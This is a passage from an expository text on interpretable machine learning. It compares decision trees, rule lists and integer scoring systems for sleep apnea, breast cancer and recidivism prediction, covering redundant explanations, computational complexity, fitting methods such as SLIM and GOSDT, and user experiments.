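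Inputs near the top of a decision tree don't necessarily matter more than those lower down. The apnea tree tests everyone's age but never tests hypertension in men of 60 or over. Age and hypertension are interchangeable in the score, so swapping them in the tree gives another ten-leaf tree with the same predictions. The gap in height is larger in a tree that predicts "yes" if any of five conditions holds. All five have the same influence, since each changes the prediction in only one of the 16 pairs of cases that differ just in that condition, but one is at the top and another is four levels below it.

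Changing a single input that the path doesn't test cannot change the prediction, and changing one that it does test may not either. For example, a man of 65 with hypertension reaches "apnea" after two tests, sex and age. The prediction would still be apnea if he were a woman or if he were 55, but not if he were both.

People often explain a prediction by its path, which can include unnecessary facts. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, compare the path with a sufficient reason, which is a set of facts about the person that fixes the prediction whatever the other inputs are. No fact in the set can be left out without losing that guarantee. The tree predicts apnea for every man with hypertension, so if the path for one such man also includes "under 60", that fact is unnecessary, and "man" and "hypertension" form a sufficient reason.

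These are the needless tests on each path of the apnea tree:

| Path | Prediction | Needless |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 60 or over | Apnea | None |
| Man, under 60, hypertension | Apnea | Under 60 |
| Man, under 60, no hypertension, BMI 30 or over | Apnea | Under 60, no hypertension |
| Man, under 60, no hypertension, BMI under 30 | No apnea | Man |
| Woman, 60 or over, hypertension | Apnea | Woman |
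| Woman, 60 or over, no hypertension, BMI 40 or over | Apnea | Woman, no hypertension |
| Woman, 60 or over, no hypertension, BMI under 40 | No apnea | 60 or over |
| Woman, under 60, hypertension, BMI 40 or over | Apnea | Woman, under 60 |
| Woman, under 60, hypertension, BMI under 40 | No apnea | Hypertension |
| Woman, under 60, no hypertension | No apnea | None |

Eight of the ten paths have at least one needless test, and 11 of the 35 tests are needless. All 11 record facts that count against the prediction. For example, being under 60 lowers the score, so it cannot be part of the reason for predicting apnea. The procedure still requires the age test, because it separates this man from those who need no further tests. But a doctor who gave the path as an explanation would be citing his being under 60 as a reason to suspect apnea.

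Needless tests are harder to spot when an input can push the prediction in either direction, depending on the branch. Izza and colleagues give a method that works for any tree. It drops one test from the path, then restores it if a case that meets the remaining tests could reach a leaf with a different prediction. It then moves on to the next test. A person could do this by hand on a small tree.

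Better tree-building cannot eliminate the problem. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) had already found irrelevant tests in trees that cannot be made any smaller. Izza and colleagues prove that such tests are unavoidable for some functions. One example is a function that is "yes" whenever at least one of m conditions holds. Whichever condition the tree tests first, the answer is "yes" if it holds, and otherwise the same problem remains with one condition fewer. The longest path to "yes" therefore consists of m − 1 noes followed by a yes, and that final yes alone is a sufficient reason. The male half of the apnea tree is an example with three conditions.

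Needless tests are also common in trees built from real data. Izza and colleagues ran two tree-building programs on 67 public datasets. On average, 32.1% of the paths had a needless test with one program, limited to a depth of six, and 46.9% did with the other. In a set of published "optimal sparse" trees, which were designed to be small for human readers, the share was between 55% and 75%. One path in such a tree has five tests, but two of them are enough. A computer can remove the needless tests in well under a second per tree, so when one is available, there is little excuse for presenting the raw path as the explanation.

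### Rule lists

A rule in a list applies only to cases that have failed every earlier rule, so it has conditions that aren't printed beside it. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, show this by rewriting a small list as an unordered set of rules. The list is "if A, yes; otherwise, if B, yes; otherwise, no". In the set, the final "otherwise" has to be written out as "not A and not B".

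The hidden conditions are harder to keep track of in a longer list. Wang and Rudin (2014), in *Falling Rule Lists*, learned this one from data on 961 breast masses:

| Rule | First condition that applies | Risk of malignancy | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irregular shape and age 60 or over | 85.2% | 230 |
| 2 | Spiculated (spiky) margin and age 45 or over | 78.1% | 64 |
| 3 | Ill-defined margin and age 60 or over | 69.2% | 39 |
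| 4 | Irregular shape | 63.4% | 153 |
| 5 | Lobular shape and density of 2 or more | 39.7% | 63 |
| 6 | Round shape and age 60 or over | 26.1% | 46 |
| 7 | None of these | 10.4% | 366 |

Although rule 4 mentions only an irregular shape, it applies only to patients under 60, because rule 1 already covers the older ones. It also leaves out patients of 45 or over with a spiculated margin, whom rule 2 covers. If someone moved rule 4 to the top with its wording unchanged, it would cover every irregular mass, and rule 1 would never apply. The risk for all patients with irregular masses is between 74% and 79%, depending on how many of the patients under rule 2 have them.

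No single number describes the influence of shape here either. For a patient of 65 with a spiculated margin, the risk is 85.2% if the shape is irregular and 78.1% if it is not. If the margin is neither spiculated nor ill-defined, changing the shape from irregular to round lowers the risk from 85.2% to 26.1%.

This list is easier to read than most because it is a falling rule list, in which the risk never rises from one rule to the next. Wang and Rudin guarantee this through the odds, the chance of malignancy divided by the chance of no malignancy. The default has odds K, and each rule's odds equal the odds of the rule below it times a factor of at least 1. From rule 7 up to rule 6, for example, the odds roughly triple. Odds of v correspond to a risk of v / (1 + v), so the risks follow the same order as the odds.

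The ordering lets a reader tell which way a change in an input can move the risk. The risk rises or stays the same if the change makes an earlier rule apply, and falls or stays the same if the current rule fails and no earlier one applies. In an ordinary list, either change could move the risk either way. The reader still has to find the new rule to know the size of the effect. Wang and Rudin also note that doctors who care only about high-risk patients can stop after the first few rules.

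A cut-off simplifies a falling list further. If a doctor acts on any risk above 50%, a patient qualifies by meeting any of the first four conditions, which can be checked in any order. Rule 4 covers everyone covered by rule 1, so three conditions are enough: an irregular shape, a spiculated margin at 45 or over, or an ill-defined margin at 60 or over. The hidden conditions no longer affect the decision, though they still affect the risk. Forcing the risks to fall can reduce accuracy, and *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists* (Chen, 2017) offers a "softly" falling version that relaxes the requirement.

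When the predictions alternate, the rule that applies may be a poor guide to why the model made its prediction. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva give an example that translates easily to the library:

> If late before and more than five books out, then "late".
>
> Otherwise, if the loan is for a month or less, then "on time".
>
> Otherwise, "late".

A borrower who has been late before, has seven books out and wants a long loan gets "late" from the first rule. That rule's two conditions are a sufficient reason for the prediction, but so is the long loan by itself, because the only rule that predicts "on time" requires a short loan. A reader who stops at the first rule, as the procedure allows, will not see that the long loan was enough.

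Unordered decision sets can be easier to explain. Siala and colleagues show that if no two rules with different predictions can apply to the same case, a person can use the rule that applies as the explanation. For that explanation to be minimal, the rule must also contain no redundant conditions. The apnea list, read as a set, meets both requirements, and each of its six rules is a sufficient reason for predicting apnea. The default prediction, "no apnea", is harder to explain because a reader must find a few facts about the patient that together make all six rules fail. The apnea set is probably not typical, since Siala and colleagues found overlaps, redundancies or both when they examined rules from widely used learning programs.

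### How hard the questions are to answer

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, by Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), compares linear models and trees with yes/no inputs by how much computation it takes to answer three questions about a prediction. In the table below, "polynomial" means that some method always finishes in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows such a method for NP-complete problems, and most researchers believe none exists. The #P-complete problems are counting problems that researchers believe are even harder.

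| Question | Linear model | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of changes that flips the prediction? | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| What is the smallest number of facts that fixes the prediction? | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest (completions) give a "yes"? | #P-complete, but polynomial with small whole-number weights | Polynomial |

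Take a man of 65 with hypertension and a BMI of 27, who has 8 points on the apnea score. To find the fewest changes that flip his prediction, a person ranks his facts by how much changing each would lower the total (sex 6, age 4, hypertension 4) and changes them in that order. Changing his sex leaves 2 points, which is still enough to predict apnea. Changing his age as well leaves −2, so it takes two changes to flip the prediction.

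The same ranking gives his smallest sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of facts that guarantees his prediction whatever the other inputs are. To find it, we keep the top-ranked facts and assume every other input is unfavourable. If we know only that he is male, his score could be as low as 0, which is too low. If we also know that he is 60 or over, his score is at least 4, so these two facts are enough.

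With a tree, one looks at the leaves that have the opposite prediction. The apnea tree has four "no apnea" leaves that this man could reach if some of his facts were different. Three of them require two changes each: age and hypertension status, sex and hypertension status, or sex and age. The fourth requires all three to change. He therefore again needs at least two changes to get the opposite prediction. Finding this number takes one pass through the tree, however large it is.

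The smallest sufficient reason is the smallest set of facts that includes at least one item from each list, and so blocks all these leaves. Here, any two of sex, age and hypertension will do. In a large tree, the lists can overlap in complicated ways, and a fact that blocks many leaves may still be a bad choice. Ranking the facts doesn't solve the problem, because a fact's importance differs from branch to branch. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees. Izza and colleagues' quick method doesn't contradict this, because it finds a reason from which no fact can be left out, and another reason with fewer facts may exist, as with the library borrower.

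Counting the cases that get a "yes" is easier with a tree than with a linear model. Every case belongs to exactly one leaf, so one can add up the cases at each "yes" leaf. Of the male profiles, 6 are at the leaf for men of 60 or over, 3 at the leaf for younger men with hypertension and 2 at the leaf for younger men with a BMI of at least 30, for a total of 11. A linear model has no such groups. Many combinations of inputs can pass the cut-off, and with weights like 1.37 and 0.08 each combination may have its own total. Turning the model into a tree doesn't help if the tree is very large, like the one with 705,432 leaves for Burgess's 21 factors.

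Small whole-number weights solve this problem because many combinations share a total. Burgess's factors have 2,097,152 combinations but only 22 totals. A person can count the combinations for each total by adding one factor at a time. With one factor, there is one way to get 0 and one way to get 1. With two, there is one way to get 0, two ways to get 1 and one way to get 2. Each new count is the sum of two old ones, so 210 additions are enough for all 21 factors. By this count, exactly half of the combinations, 1,048,576, total 11 points or more. The work grows with the size of the points, so this shortcut helps little if the points run into the millions. Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can still approximate the count efficiently for such weights.

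Counting completions can show how much an input influences the decision. The score predicts apnea for 11 of the male profiles and 5 of the female ones. Because being male never lowers the score, the difference of 6 is the number of pairs in which sex changes the prediction. Small whole-number points therefore help readers gauge influence, as Ustun and Rudin claim, but readers have to do the counting themselves to find the influence on decisions.

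Of these models, rule lists make it hardest to see how much each input matters. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that finding even one sufficient reason from which no fact can be left out is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) for lists, whereas it takes polynomial time for trees. The difficulty comes from the hidden conditions. If all the rules predict "no" and the default is "yes", a case gets "yes" only by failing every rule. Deciding whether any such case exists is equivalent to the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. The questions about changes and completions are therefore hard for lists too.

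Worst-case results arguably have little bearing on a model with five yes/no inputs, because anyone with a sheet of paper can go through all 32 combinations, whatever the form of the model. Barceló and colleagues describe the focus on the worst case as a limitation and do not present their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) addresses this limitation by examining which features of a model make the questions hard. Problems that look intractable in general can become efficiently solvable when the explanations are short or when some other quantity, such as the number of rules, is small.

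The objection is right about small models, and a polynomial method can also be too much work for a person. Few people would do 210 additions to find out how often a parole score gives a yes. The complexity results are better evidence about which questions become difficult as a model grows than about which form is easier to read at five inputs. Finding that out requires watching people use each form.

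## Accuracy at a size a person can handle

A score with five rows is easy to work out by hand, even if it predicts poorly. Panels of doctors agreed on the points for many medical scores, including CHADS2. Newer methods use a computer to search for the most accurate model that is small enough to work by hand. These methods differ between types of model, such as scoring systems and decision trees, and a type can do badly in a benchmark because of the method used to fit it.

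### Fitting scores

Ustun and Rudin fitted the apnea score with a method they call SLIM, short for supersparse linear integer model. It looks for the whole-number points that minimise

> error rate + C₀ × (number of non-zero points) + ε × (sum of the points, ignoring signs)

The error rate is the share of past cases that the score gets wrong. C₀ is the penalty for each row, and equals the most accuracy that SLIM allows to be lost in removing one. With C₀ = 0.01 and the sleep clinic's 1,922 patients, SLIM keeps a row only if it reduces the number of wrong predictions by at least 20. For the apnea score, Ustun and Rudin set C₀ so low that the penalties for all 33 candidate inputs add up to less than the penalty for one mistake, and limited the score to five rows instead.

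The last term breaks ties. Doubling all the points and the constant changes neither the predictions nor the number of rows, so the first two terms are the same for both versions. The tiny penalty ε makes the version with smaller numbers score better, but is too small to outweigh even one mistake or one row. The resulting numbers are therefore coprime, meaning no whole number above 1 divides them all. The apnea points are all even, but the full set of numbers is still coprime because the constant is −1.

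The lasso replaces both of SLIM's main terms with smoother ones that a computer can minimise quickly. It typically replaces the error count with a loss that grows with the size of the mistake, so a few badly misclassified patients can shift the weights to fit them better. Its penalty is twice as large for a weight of 2 as for a weight of 1, whereas SLIM's is the same for any nonzero weight. The lasso therefore shrinks the weights it keeps as well as removing others.

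SLIM's exact search takes a lot of computing time. With at most five of 33 inputs, points from −10 to 10 and a constant from −100 to 100, there are about 150 trillion possible scoring systems. An integer-programming solver can rule out large groups of them without trying each one, but Ustun and Rudin still gave it an hour per scoring system.

Having so few candidates has a statistical benefit, since a model from a small set has less room to fit the quirks of past cases. Ustun and Rudin use a standard bound for this. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in a set of M candidates satisfies

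> error on new cases ≤ error on past cases + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2N)

where N is the number of past cases. For 1,922 patients, 150 trillion candidates and δ = 0.05, the last term is 9.6 percentage points. Without the five-row limit it would be 16.8. In practice the apnea score lost much less than this. Its sensitivity, the share of apnea patients it detects, was 62.0% on the patients used to fit it and 61.4% in cross-validation, which tests models on patients left out of the fitting.

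A score fitted to make yes/no predictions may give poor probabilities. For risk scores, Ustun and Rudin developed RiskSLIM, which keeps the penalty per row but replaces the error rate with the logistic loss. The loss for each case is −ln(p), where p is the probability the score assigned to the actual outcome. The loss is 0.11 when p is 90%, 0.51 when it is 60% and 2.30 when it is 10%, so the method penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The aim is calibration, which means that about 20% of patients with a stated risk of 20% should turn out to have the condition. RiskSLIM doesn't need ε, because doubling the points changes the probabilities and hence the loss.

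When RiskSLIM finishes, it also proves that no other allowed score has a lower objective value. If the score still performs badly on the data, the developer knows that the cause is the limits placed on the score, not the search. These limits can be specific, such as at most three age thresholds, or no row for men unless there is also one for hypertension or BMI. The proof can take hours. On artificial data with 50,000 cases and 20 inputs, the method came within 10% of the best value in 9 minutes and found the best score after 234 minutes.

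### Rounding

The traditional shortcut is to fit real-valued weights and round them. Ustun and Rudin cite SAPS II, a score for the risk of death in intensive care, whose makers multiplied each weight by ten and rounded to the nearest whole number. In the lasso formula for apnea, this rule turns the weight for snoring from 0.13 into 1, hypertension from 0.12 into 1, and being female from −0.26 into −3, and it turns the constant from −0.17 into −2.

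The original formula predicts apnea only for men who snore and have hypertension, whose total is 0.08. The rounded formula gives these men 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is not above zero, so it never predicts apnea. Each rounding error is at most 0.4 on the new scale, but the three that affect these men all lower their total, and together they reduce it to exactly zero.

The choice of multiplier matters, and 10 has no special advantage. Multiplying by 8 instead gives 1, 1, −2 and a constant of −1, and preserves all the predictions. Multiplying by 100 would also preserve them, but then a person would have to add 13 and 12 and subtract 17.

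Rounding also damages probabilities. If the six weights from Liu and colleagues that round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 belonged to a logistic regression with a constant of −0.8, a patient with only the last three conditions would have a total of 0.47 + 0.23 + 0.15 − 0.8 = 0.05, for a risk of 51%. Rounding the weights and the constant changes the total to −1 and the risk to 27%. The three conditions that rounding removes each have a small weight, but together they add up to about as much as the second-largest weight.

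A more careful version is select-regress-and-round, from Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and colleagues. It selects a handful of inputs, adding one at a time, and fits a logistic regression to them. It then rescales the weights so that the largest has a chosen size, such as 2 or 3, and rounds them. The user sets the cut-off separately. With a largest weight of 2, the weights in the apnea formula become 1, 1 and −2, and a cut-off of 2 restores the original predictions. Ordinary statistical software can do this in seconds. Zeng and colleagues mention a score for police stops in New York that Goel and others built by rounding a logistic regression.

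FasterRisk, developed by Liu and colleagues, is a compromise between simple rounding and RiskSLIM. It searches for good sparse models with real-valued weights, keeping several candidates at each step, and then swaps inputs to find others that fit almost as well. For each model, it tries many multipliers for the weights and rounds the results one by one, up or down, whichever worsens the fit less given the roundings already made. This avoids the accumulation of rounding errors that ruined the apnea formula. The method takes minutes at most and gives the user several scoring systems to choose from, but unlike RiskSLIM, it comes with no proof that a better one doesn't exist.

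### Fitting trees and rule lists

Greedy methods such as CART can miss a good small tree because some tests help only in combination. Suppose that loans are repaid late when exactly one of two conditions holds, and that all four combinations are equally common. A tree with four leaves can test both conditions and predict every loan correctly. But after a test of either condition alone, half of the loans in each branch are still late. Neither test improves the predictions by itself, so CART may start with an irrelevant input that happens to look slightly useful.

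Optimal methods judge the whole tree. GOSDT (generalized optimal sparse decision trees), which Jimmy Lin and colleagues published in 2020, minimises

> error rate + λ × (number of leaves)

CORELS (certifiably optimal rule lists), from Elaine Angelino and colleagues in 2017, does the same for rule lists, with a penalty for each rule. It chooses rules from a set that another program has prepared. In both methods, λ has the same role as C₀ in SLIM. With λ = 0.02 and 1,922 patients, each extra leaf has to correct at least 39 predictions.

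The penalty for each leaf also shortens the search, because a leaf with 38 mistakes or fewer is never worth splitting. Even a perfect split would remove too few mistakes to offset the penalty for the extra leaf. Such shortcuts are essential, since with only 20 yes/no inputs there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026, *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*).

PRAXIS, the method in that paper, looks further ahead than CART without searching every tree. To judge a test, it completes the tree greedily on both sides and counts the mistakes and leaves. In the loan example, it would try one condition, split both sides on the other, and find the tree that makes no mistakes. PRAXIS returns nearly all the trees whose objective is within a few per cent of the best, so that a user can pick one that makes sense. On up to 50 versions of public datasets, the best tree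 it found always had the same objective as the optimum. On a dataset of news articles it took under three minutes, while one exact method needed more than 20 hours and GOSDT ran out of memory.

### The sleep apnea comparison

The doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital set three conditions for their apnea model. It could use at most five inputs, it had to agree with medical knowledge about the direction of each effect, and it could falsely predict apnea for at most 20% of the patients without it. Within those limits, they wanted the highest possible sensitivity. Ustun and Rudin compared SLIM with eight other methods by cross-validation. These are seven of the nine results:

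| Method | Size of final model | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 5 points | 61.4% | 20.9% |
| Lasso | 3 weights | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Elastic net | 3 weights | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Ridge regression | 30 weights | 66.0% | 20.6% |
| CART | 8 leaves | 93.0% | 70.4% |
| C5.0 tree | 39 leaves | 81.3% | 42.9% |
| C5.0 rules | 26 rules | 84.0% | 43.0% |

Ridge regression shrinks weights without setting them to zero, and C5.0, another greedy program, builds trees or rules. SLIM met the 20% cap on the data used for fitting but slightly exceeded it in cross-validation, so Ustun and Rudin allowed the other methods up to 20.9% as well. Only SLIM, the lasso and the elastic net met all three conditions. SLIM's model has five inputs and fits on a card, yet its sensitivity was less than five points below that of ridge regression, which used 30 weights.

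SLIM's large lead over the lasso is weak evidence about how whole-number weights compare with real ones. A scoring system is a sparse linear model, so some sparse linear model with real weights must do at least as well as the SLIM score, but the lasso didn't find one. Ustun and Rudin tried 39,000 combinations of settings for the lasso, and only 4.8% met all the conditions. The best of these had a false positive rate of 8.6%, using less than half of the permitted false alarms. With SLIM, they could build the cap on false positives directly into the search. The lasso and elastic net needed at least eight weights to match SLIM's sensitivity.

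The trees failed partly because of the fitting methods. The apnea score is equivalent to a tree with ten leaves, which has the same sensitivity and false positive rate. If the score meets the cap, so does a tree with five leaves that predicts apnea only for men who are 60 or over, have hypertension or have a BMI of at least 30. This tree flags only patients whom the score also flags, so it can't produce more false positives, although it misses the women whom the score detects. CART and C5.0 didn't find a tree that met the cap with any of the 39 settings that Ustun and Rudin tried for each.

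The ranking also depends on what the doctors asked for. Because 76.9% of the clinic's patients had apnea, predicting apnea for everybody would be right for about 77% of them. Based on the figures in the table, SLIM's score is right for about 65% of patients and CART's tree for about 78%. The score would therefore have been of little use if the doctors had wanted only to make the fewest mistakes.

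### The recidivism comparison

In a larger test, Zeng and colleagues used their records of released prisoners to predict six outcomes within three years of release, from arrest for any offence (59% of the prisoners) to arrest for murder or manslaughter (0.7%). The error rate is a useless measure for rare outcomes, because a model that never predicts an arrest for murder or manslaughter is right 99.3% of the time. They therefore fitted each method 19 times per outcome, varying the penalty for a missed arrest relative to a false alarm, and plotted the share of arrests detected against the share of false alarms. The area under this curve (AUC) is 1 for perfect predictions and 0.5 for guessing. They measured it on a third of the prisoners, who were not used in the fitting.

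| Arrest for | Share arrested | SLIM | Lasso | CART | C5.0 tree | Random forest | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Drugs | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| General violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
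| Fatal violence | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Random forests and boosting combine many trees and are far too large to work by hand. The lasso models in this table had no size limit. SLIM's scoring systems had at most eight rows, yet they came within 0.02 of the best method on five of the six outcomes and fell 0.08 short on the sixth, fatal violence. For arrest for any offence, eight of the nine methods scored 0.72 or 0.73, which suggests that this outcome can't be predicted much better from these records.

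The trees were also usually too large. Zeng and colleagues could rarely get a CART or C5.0 model with at most eight leaves or rules. They did get a CART model that small for predicting arrest for any offence, and it did about as well as SLIM and a small lasso model. All three correctly flagged between 70% and 79% of the people who were arrested and wrongly flagged 43% to 48% of those who were not.

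Under the same size limit, a scoring system can be more detailed than a decision tree but also take more work to use. A score with eight yes/no rows can distinguish up to 256 combinations of inputs, while a tree with eight leaves divides people into eight groups. But the score may take eight checks per person, and the tree takes only three if it is balanced.

### Trees from better methods

The developers of SLIM made both comparisons, and both used trees built by greedy programs. The comparisons may therefore have favoured SLIM, whose scores were carefully optimised, over trees that were not. Zeng and colleagues partly concede this, suggesting that greedy fitting rather than the tree form explains the failures on rare outcomes, and that better-optimised trees might avoid them. The random forest results support this explanation, since the forest's trees had no depth limit and it still did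 no better than guessing on fatal violence. The yes/no inputs may also have put trees at a disadvantage. CART and C5.0 trees improved by 4.6% on drug arrests when Zeng and colleagues added continuous versions of the inputs.

Later work with better tree-building methods supports only part of the objection. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared GOSDT with ordinary greedy trees on 79 public classification datasets. It measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and most of its positive predictions are correct. The two kinds of tree scored about the same, with the greedy ones slightly ahead. GOSDT's trees were much smaller but took about 100 times as long to fit.

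Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, found something similar with trees that can pass difficult cases to a larger model. They built some trees with CART, which is greedy, and others by exact search. Over 15 datasets, the error rates of their three methods were within 0.60 percentage points of one another on average. Gaps of up to 10.9 points appeared on several small datasets, but no method was consistently better. This evidence is indirect, because passing cases on may hide some weaknesses of the greedy trees.

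Neither team includes anyone who developed SLIM, and their results suggest that greedy fitting loses little accuracy if the tree can be large. Billa and colleagues allowed their greedy trees a depth of six, or up to 64 leaves. But a greedy tree that needs 30 leaves to match an optimal tree with eight will do worse when cut down to eight. The objection to greedy fitting is therefore strongest for models small enough to work by hand. Zeng and colleagues probably had difficulty getting small trees because of the programs they used.

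Better search may not make trees accurate on rare outcomes. Billa and colleagues found that GOSDT's performance was particularly sensitive to imbalance between the classes. Its objective would explain this, since it minimises the unweighted error rate plus a penalty for each leaf. If 0.7% of prisoners commit a killing and the penalty is 1% per leaf, the optimal tree is a single leaf that predicts "no" for everyone. The user has to give missed cases more weight, as Zeng and colleagues did for all their methods.

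None of these later studies compares an optimised score with an optimised tree of the same size. They show that a fair comparison would have tested SLIM against a smaller tree, but do not show how accurate that tree would have been on the apnea or prison data.

### The cost of a single path

A rule list with only one condition per rule can represent fewer patterns than a tree, because at least one outcome of each test must lead straight to a prediction. In the example of loans that come back late when exactly one of two conditions holds, such a list gets at most three of the four combinations right. Lists with several conditions per rule avoid this problem but take longer to read.

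In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) measured how this restriction affects accuracy on 21 datasets. They extended falling rule lists to trees. Whenever a test leads to a leaf on one side and more tests on the other, the leaf's risk must be at least as high as that of any leaf reached through those tests. Their objective is the error rate plus a penalty μ for each test that has further tests on both sides. With μ = 1, the penalty is so large that only lists remain. With μ = 0.01, the tree can branch this way if doing so corrects more than 1% of the predictions.

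They also counted the conditions that a person has to check for each truly positive case, such as a patient who dies. The lists needed fewer conditions than the trees on 20 of the 21 datasets, with a mean of 2.0 against 2.9. But the lists had a higher error on new cases on 18 datasets, and their mean error was 28.6%, against 23.3% for the trees. The difference in error varied a great deal. Both had an error of 29.8% on a dataset about restaurant coupons, but on one that rates cars, the error was 37.6% with lists and 14.1% with trees.

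Few conditions can also be a bad sign, so a count of steps means little without the error rate. On one artificial dataset, the lists needed only 0.47 conditions per positive case because many of them consisted of a single prediction with no conditions. The lists missed 94% of the positive cases.

The falling requirement can also make a model less accurate. Babbar and colleagues compared their falling trees with optimal sparse trees that had a penalty for each leaf but no falling requirement. On a dataset of mushrooms, the falling trees needed fewer conditions per positive case (2.5 against 3.6) but had a higher error (3.0% against 0.7%). On credit data from the company FICO, the errors were equal and the falling trees needed more conditions (2.9 against 2.1). Falling trees and lists are most useful when someone has to find the high-risk cases quickly and can accept more mistakes overall.

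### Additive effects and interactions

Which kind of small model is most accurate depends on how the inputs combine. A score works well when effects add up, because an equivalent tree may need far more leaves than the score has rows. For example, if the right answer is "yes" when at least three of five conditions hold, a score with 1 point for each condition gets all 32 combinations right. A tree needs 20 leaves to do the same, and the best tree with eight leaves gets 27 right.

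Interactions have the opposite effect. If the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds, a tree with four leaves is always right, but no score on those two conditions gets more than three of the four combinations right. The loss is smaller for the library tree, where loan length matters only for borrowers who have never been late. Points can get seven of the eight combinations right, for example with 2 points for a long loan, 1 for more than five books, −1 for a past late return and a cut-off at 2. This score is wrong only for a borrower with a past late return, more than five books and a short loan.

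That score is accurate but misleading. Its −1 suggests that a past late return makes another one less likely. In the tree, a past late return changes the prediction from "on time" to "late" for one combination of the other inputs and from "late" to "on time" for another. A score can therefore leave out an interaction with little loss of accuracy and still give a wrong idea of how much an input matters.

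Scores therefore suit additive effects, while trees, or lists with enough conditions per rule, suit strong interactions. This follows from the structure of each form, but benchmarks give it little direct support. Billa and colleagues tried to predict the best classifier from properties of the data, such as the number of inputs, the balance of the classes and the overlap between them, and mostly failed. The one clear pattern was that when a single input separated the classes well, logistic regression ranked higher and greedy trees lower. None of these properties measures interactions directly, so the result doesn't refute the argument, but it does mean that a quick look at a dataset won't reveal the best form.

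On real data the differences can also be small. In the prison records, the share of people arrested again rises from 32% among those with no earlier arrest to 70% among those with at least five. It falls with age, from 71% among those released between 18 and 24 to 41% among those released at 40 or over. A score can easily capture such steady trends, as can a tree with a few well-placed cuts. Any interactions between the factors probably add little when predicting arrest for any offence, since in Zeng and colleagues' results random forests and boosting, which can use interactions freely, beat the eight-row scores by only 0.01.

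## Experiments that compare the forms

A tree should be easier to run by hand than a weighted sum because it takes fewer steps, while a sum should show more clearly how much each input matters. A few research teams have tested such expectations by giving people models of different forms and grading their answers.

### A tree against a weighted sum

Slack and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,000 people recruited online, all with at least a high-school education. They gave each person a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model whose total goes through the logistic function) and a small neural network, in random order. The network had three hidden nodes, each with its own weighted sum, and a further sum that combined their results.

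For each model, people first did one forward simulation with a yes or no answer. One input then changed slightly, and they answered a "what if" question about the new prediction. Half of the correct answers were yes, and the small change flipped the prediction half of the time, so someone who guessed or repeated the first answer would be right about 50% of the time.

The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said that they had really tried:

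| Model | Forward simulation right | "What if" right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

The tree's lead over the regression is far too large to be due to chance on both tasks. The regression's small lead over the network in forward simulation could be due to chance, but its lead on the "what if" question probably isn't. On that question, people using the network did no better than guessing.

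The percentage of correct answers on yes/no questions overstates how many people worked out the answer, because some guess correctly. If everyone who couldn't work out an answer guessed, 77% right would mean that 54% had worked it out, and 64% right would mean that 27% had. This correction is rough, because a person who makes a multiplication error isn't guessing, but it suggests that most people couldn't reliably run the regression.

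More surprisingly, people did no better on the "what if" question than on the forward simulation. Someone who already had the right total for the regression needed only one multiplication and one addition to update it, and their earlier calculations were still on the screen. Mistakes carried over from the first task explain only part of this result. Of the people who got the regression's first prediction right, 72% also got the second right, compared with 83% for the tree.

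The way the researchers presented the regression probably explains much of its poor showing. In one example, the inputs had values such as −218 and −220, and the weights were numbers such as 0.2 and −0.09. People multiplied each input by its weight, typed in the results, added them up and added a constant of 0.02. They then had to work out

1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total))

and answer yes if the result was at least 0.5. The instructions suggested typing this formula into Google, so the task wasn't entirely by hand. It was also unnecessary, because the result is at least 0.5 exactly when the total is at least zero. Nobody who uses the apnea score multiplies anything, handles a decimal or needs a logistic formula, so the experiment was no test of integer points.

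In another respect, the experiment put the trees at a disadvantage. The data were artificial and simple enough for every type of model to classify all the test cases correctly, so a straight boundary must have separated the yeses from the noes. The researchers had rotated the data in three of the four datasets, which would make that boundary slope, and a tree can only follow a slope in steps. The tree that takes ten tests to reach one of its answers has only two inputs. A linear model suits such data better, but people still did better with the trees.

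The inputs were meaningless letters, so people could not rely on what they knew about a subject. A fault in the survey also lost the answers for two of the eight cases on one dataset's tree, but that is too little missing data to explain a gap of 13 percentage points.

### Counting operations

To predict how well people could run a model, Slack and colleagues tried counting the operations a computer performs when running it. In a tree, each test takes three operations: fetching a value, comparing it with the threshold and checking whether the path has reached a leaf. The leaf adds two more. A case that reaches its answer at depth d takes 3d + 2 operations, which gives the 17 at depth five and 32 at depth ten in their example. By the same formula, the apnea tree takes 8 operations for a man of 60 or over and at most 14 for anyone.

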